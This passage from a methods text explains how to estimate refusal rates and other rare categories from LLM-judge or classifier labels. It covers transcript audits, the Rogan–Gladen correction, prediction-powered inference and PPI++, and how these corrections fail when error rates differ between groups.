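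*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an extreme case, a food-ordering agent with an automatic check on its conversations. The check flagged none of the 100 test conversations in one batch, but people who read the transcripts confirmed 23 distinct defects, all of which a team reviewing only flagged conversations would have missed. An LLM judge had been scoring the conversations, but its scores were not connected to the check, which responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted suspected bugs in 125, and the check passed all 125.

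The remedy is to have people read a random sample of the transcripts that would otherwise get no review. The sample has to be fairly large because missed refusals are rare. Of the invented team's unflagged transcripts, 1.2% contain a refusal, so a sample of 100 would contain no refusals about 30% of the time. A sample of 500 would contain about 6. With 6 in 500, the Wilson interval for the share of unflagged transcripts that are missed refusals is 0.6% to 2.6%, or roughly 50 to 220 transcripts in total.

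If the team also reads all 1,540 flagged transcripts and finds the 400 refusals among them, it can estimate that the whole collection contains between about 450 and 620 refusals. By then, it will have read about a fifth of the collection.

The precautions for gold labels apply here too, including having two people read at least part of the sample, because an audit by one person can also undercount. When Zhang and colleagues had two annotators independently check the same 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common.

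### Correcting the refusal rate

A team that only wants to know how common refusals are can correct the flagged share for the classifier's known errors. The flagged share *p* includes the refusals that the classifier catches and the other transcripts that it flags by mistake. With recall *r*, specificity *s* (one minus the false-positive rate) and prevalence π,

$$p = r\pi + (1-s)(1-\pi)$$

Solving for π gives an estimator that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

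$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{p + s - 1}{r + s - 1}$$

The invented team has *p* = 0.154, *r* = 0.80 and *s* = 0.88, so

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{0.154 + 0.88 - 1}{0.80 + 0.88 - 1} = \frac{0.034}{0.68} = 5\%$$

This is the true prevalence, but only because the example assumes that the team knows both error rates exactly. In reality it has estimated them from 100 refusals and 300 other transcripts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a variance that includes all three sources of uncertainty:

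$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\pi}) \approx \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{N} + (1-\hat{\pi})^2\,\dfrac{s(1-s)}{m_0} + \hat{\pi}^2\,\dfrac{r(1-r)}{m_1}}{(r+s-1)^2}$$

*N* is the number of transcripts the classifier labelled, *m*₁ the number of labelled refusals and *m*₀ the number of labelled non-refusals. If the team knew both rates exactly, only the first term would remain and the 95% interval would run from 4% to 6%. With all three terms, the standard error is 2.7 percentage points and the interval runs from 0 to about 10%.

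About 95% of this variance comes from the false-positive rate, because nearly all the transcripts are negative and so could be falsely flagged. The same flagged share would imply a prevalence of 7.7% if the true false-positive rate were 10%, and 0.6% if it were 15%. At 16%, which is still within the team's margin of error, the formula gives a negative number. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) warns that this happens whenever the flagged share is below the false-positive rate. A negative estimate is a sign that the flags contain too little information to estimate prevalence, and replacing it with zero doesn't fix that. A check that flags nothing, like the one on the food-ordering agent, can't be corrected.

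The correction can also be small. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a classifier to look for security vulnerabilities in "skills", which are add-ons for AI agents, and flagged 26.1% of them. On 200 skills that people had checked, the classifier's recall was 82.5% and its specificity 94.2%, which gives a corrected figure of 26.5%. The missed vulnerabilities and the false alarms nearly cancelled out. If only 5% of skills had been vulnerable, a classifier with the same error rates would have flagged almost 10%.

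In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether the two points in each of 65,704 pairs, taken from reviews of scientific papers, were similar. On 164 pairs with human labels, its recall was 87.1% and its specificity was 96.8%. To get an interval, the researchers repeated the correction 10,000 times, each time resampling the papers and drawing new error rates around the measured ones. This simulation is easier to adapt than the variance formula when texts come in clusters, such as many transcripts from one task.

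### Combining model labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't estimate recall or specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, begin with the average of the model's labels on a large set and subtract its average error on a small set that people have also labelled:

$$\hat{\pi}_{PPI} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{x}_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x_j) - y_j\bigr)$$

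The model's label *f* and the human label *y* are 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The large set has *N* transcripts *x̃ᵢ* without human labels, and the small set has *n* transcripts *xⱼ* with them. Suppose people label a random 500 of the 10,000 new transcripts and find 25 refusals, while the classifier flags 77 of the same 500. The classifier's average error is (77 − 25)/500, or 10.4 percentage points. Subtracting this from the flagged share of 15.4% gives an estimated refusal rate of 5%.

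The 95% interval is

$$\hat{\pi}_{PPI} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{\sigma}^2_{f-y}}{n} + \frac{\hat{\sigma}^2_f}{N}}$$

where the first variance is that of the model's errors and the second that of its labels. If the model rarely errs, the first term is small and the interval is narrower than one from the 500 human labels alone.

The method makes no assumption about how good the classifier is, but it does make assumptions about the data. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, explain the main ones:

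- The transcripts with human labels have to be a random sample of the same population as the rest. The enriched test set isn't. There the classifier flagged 29% of transcripts and people labelled 25% as refusals, an average error of only 4 points, so PPI would give 15.4% − 4%, or 11.4%.
- The model must be independent of the human labels used for the correction. For a prompted classifier, this rules out any transcripts the team read while revising its prompt, since the errors on those are unusually low. Song and colleagues call this double-dipping and show that it makes intervals too narrow.

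Lee and colleagues emphasise that when prevalence differs between the labelled and unlabelled data, PPI becomes biased, but the Rogan–Gladen estimator stays correct as long as recall and specificity are the same in both. Rogan–Gladen is therefore the right choice for a team that has only an enriched test set. A team that sampled at known rates can also use those rates to weight the human labels. *Beyond Hard Labels* mentions a related method, design-based supervised learning, which was made for labels sampled in this way.

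PPI can also be less precise than ignoring the model altogether. Song and colleagues show that, when people have labelled only a small share of the data, it helps only if the variance of the model's labels is less than twice their covariance with the human ones. The invented classifier fails this test because it raises so many false alarms. A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight λ:

$$\hat{\pi}_{PPI++} = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(\bar{f}_{N} - \bar{f}_{n})$$

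Here *ȳ* is the share of refusals among the human labels, and the two *f̄* terms are the flagged shares in the large and small sets. Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels. The program sets λ to about 0.24 here, the value that minimizes the variance.

This table compares the methods for the invented team, assuming that the error rates in the sample match those in the whole collection:

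| How the team uses 500 human labels | Estimate and 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 5% ± 4.4 points |
| PPI | 5% ± 3.0 points |
| Random sample, human labels only | 5% ± 1.9 points |
| PPI++ | 5% ± 1.8 points |
| 210 flagged and 290 unflagged transcripts, weighted by group size | 5% ± 1.4 points |

PPI++ helps a little, making the 500 human labels about as informative as 595. The classifier's labels on the other 9,500 transcripts therefore add less information than 100 more human labels would. The last method does best here. It uses the classifier only to choose which transcripts people read, as in the sampling by group described earlier. Its margin of error is approximate, because the unflagged sample would contain only three or four missed refusals.

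These results depend on the classifier and the prevalence. If the classifier kept its recall of 80% but flagged only 1% of transcripts without a refusal, PPI++ would do much better. The team could also use recalibrated probabilities instead of 0 and 1 for *f*. *Beyond Hard Labels* finds that this choice can affect how precise the final estimate is.

### How the corrections perform on real data

Most of the recent tests use data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. Researchers have an LLM judge the same pairs and use some of the votes to correct its verdicts. Lee and colleagues applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to GPT-4.1-mini's judgments of six models, using 10% of the votes to estimate the judge's error rates. The correction removed most of the bias. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of 100 random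 splits, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the methods on three pairs of models, with between 414 and 494 votes each and two LLM judges. They also used 10% of the votes for the correction, so each estimate rested on fewer than 50 human labels. These are the average widths of their 90% intervals:

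| Method | Width of interval |
|---|---|
| PPI++ | 27 to 30 points |
| PPI | 35 to 44 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76 to 96 points |

An interval 76 points wide is useless for comparing models. Chen and colleagues also prove that, if the labelled examples are chosen at random, PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples unless the judge is perfect. For some judges and pairs, the uncorrected interval never contained the true win rate in 1,000 random splits.

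Human labels might give a better estimate when used directly than when used to correct a judge. Lee and colleagues worked out when a judge with the Rogan–Gladen correction beats the same number of human labels used directly. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena beat the labels, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini did beat them. The corrected judge's advantage is greatest when prevalence is near 50%, so the method is less likely to help with a rare category such as refusals.

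PPI++ can work with a weaker model, but the model still has to be reasonably good. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), LLM preferences were only weakly correlated with human ones, and PPI++ reduced the error only marginally. Song and colleagues cite a result for normally distributed data in which PPI++ beats using the *n* human labels alone only if the correlation between model and human labels exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2). That is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.04 for 500. The invented classifier's correlation of about 0.41 is high enough, though only narrowly when the sample is very small.

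*Paying for Too Many Tokens?* (2026) suggests using 100 to 200 human labels. It used prediction-powered inference (PPI) to estimate relationships between variables from LLM labels on 1,000 videos. With 80 human labels, the 95% intervals contained the right answer 91% to 96% of the time in one dataset, and the estimates varied a lot between samples. With 200, the intervals contained the right answer at least 95% of the time. A rare category needs more labels because few of the labelled examples would belong to it. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for calculating the number in advance from the model's accuracy.

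### Comparing groups with different error rates

Corrections can make a comparison worse if a team measures the classifier's error rates once and applies them to every group. In the earlier example, agents A and B both refuse in 5% of transcripts, but the classifier's false-positive rate is 12% on A's transcripts and 6% on B's. The classifier flags 9.7% of B's transcripts. With the error rates for B's transcripts, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives 5%. With the rates for A's, it gives (0.097 − 0.12)/0.68, or −3.4%.

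Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data. Two LLM judges graded answers to biology questions from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was in fact 4.8 points more accurate. These are the results with Mistral Large as the judge:

| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
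| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate human labels | 14.9 points | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Correcting with shared error rates more than doubled an error that was already in the wrong direction, and most readers would have found the resulting interval convincing. PPI++ gave the correct direction but overestimated the lead, and its interval narrowly excluded the true value.

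Fiedler attributes the problem to *J*, which is recall plus specificity minus 1. *J* is 0 for a judge that guesses at random and 1 for a perfect judge. Because the Rogan–Gladen formula divides by *J*, any error in the assumed rates is multiplied by 1/*J*. Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so the error on Gemma's could be multiplied by about 11. The invented classifier has a *J* of 0.68, so its error could be multiplied by only about 1.5.

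Fiedler recommends reporting recall, specificity and *J* for each group, with intervals, and making a weaker claim if *J* is low or differs between groups. Similar values don't guarantee a safe comparison. On maths questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate and the difference in *J* was within the margin of error, the shared correction still produced a clear but false difference.

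The invented team should therefore label a separate random sample from each agent. With 500 human labels and 10,000 classified transcripts per agent, PPI++ would give each refusal rate a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points. The margin for the difference between the agents would be about 2.5 points, so the team probably couldn't distinguish refusal rates of 5% and 6%.
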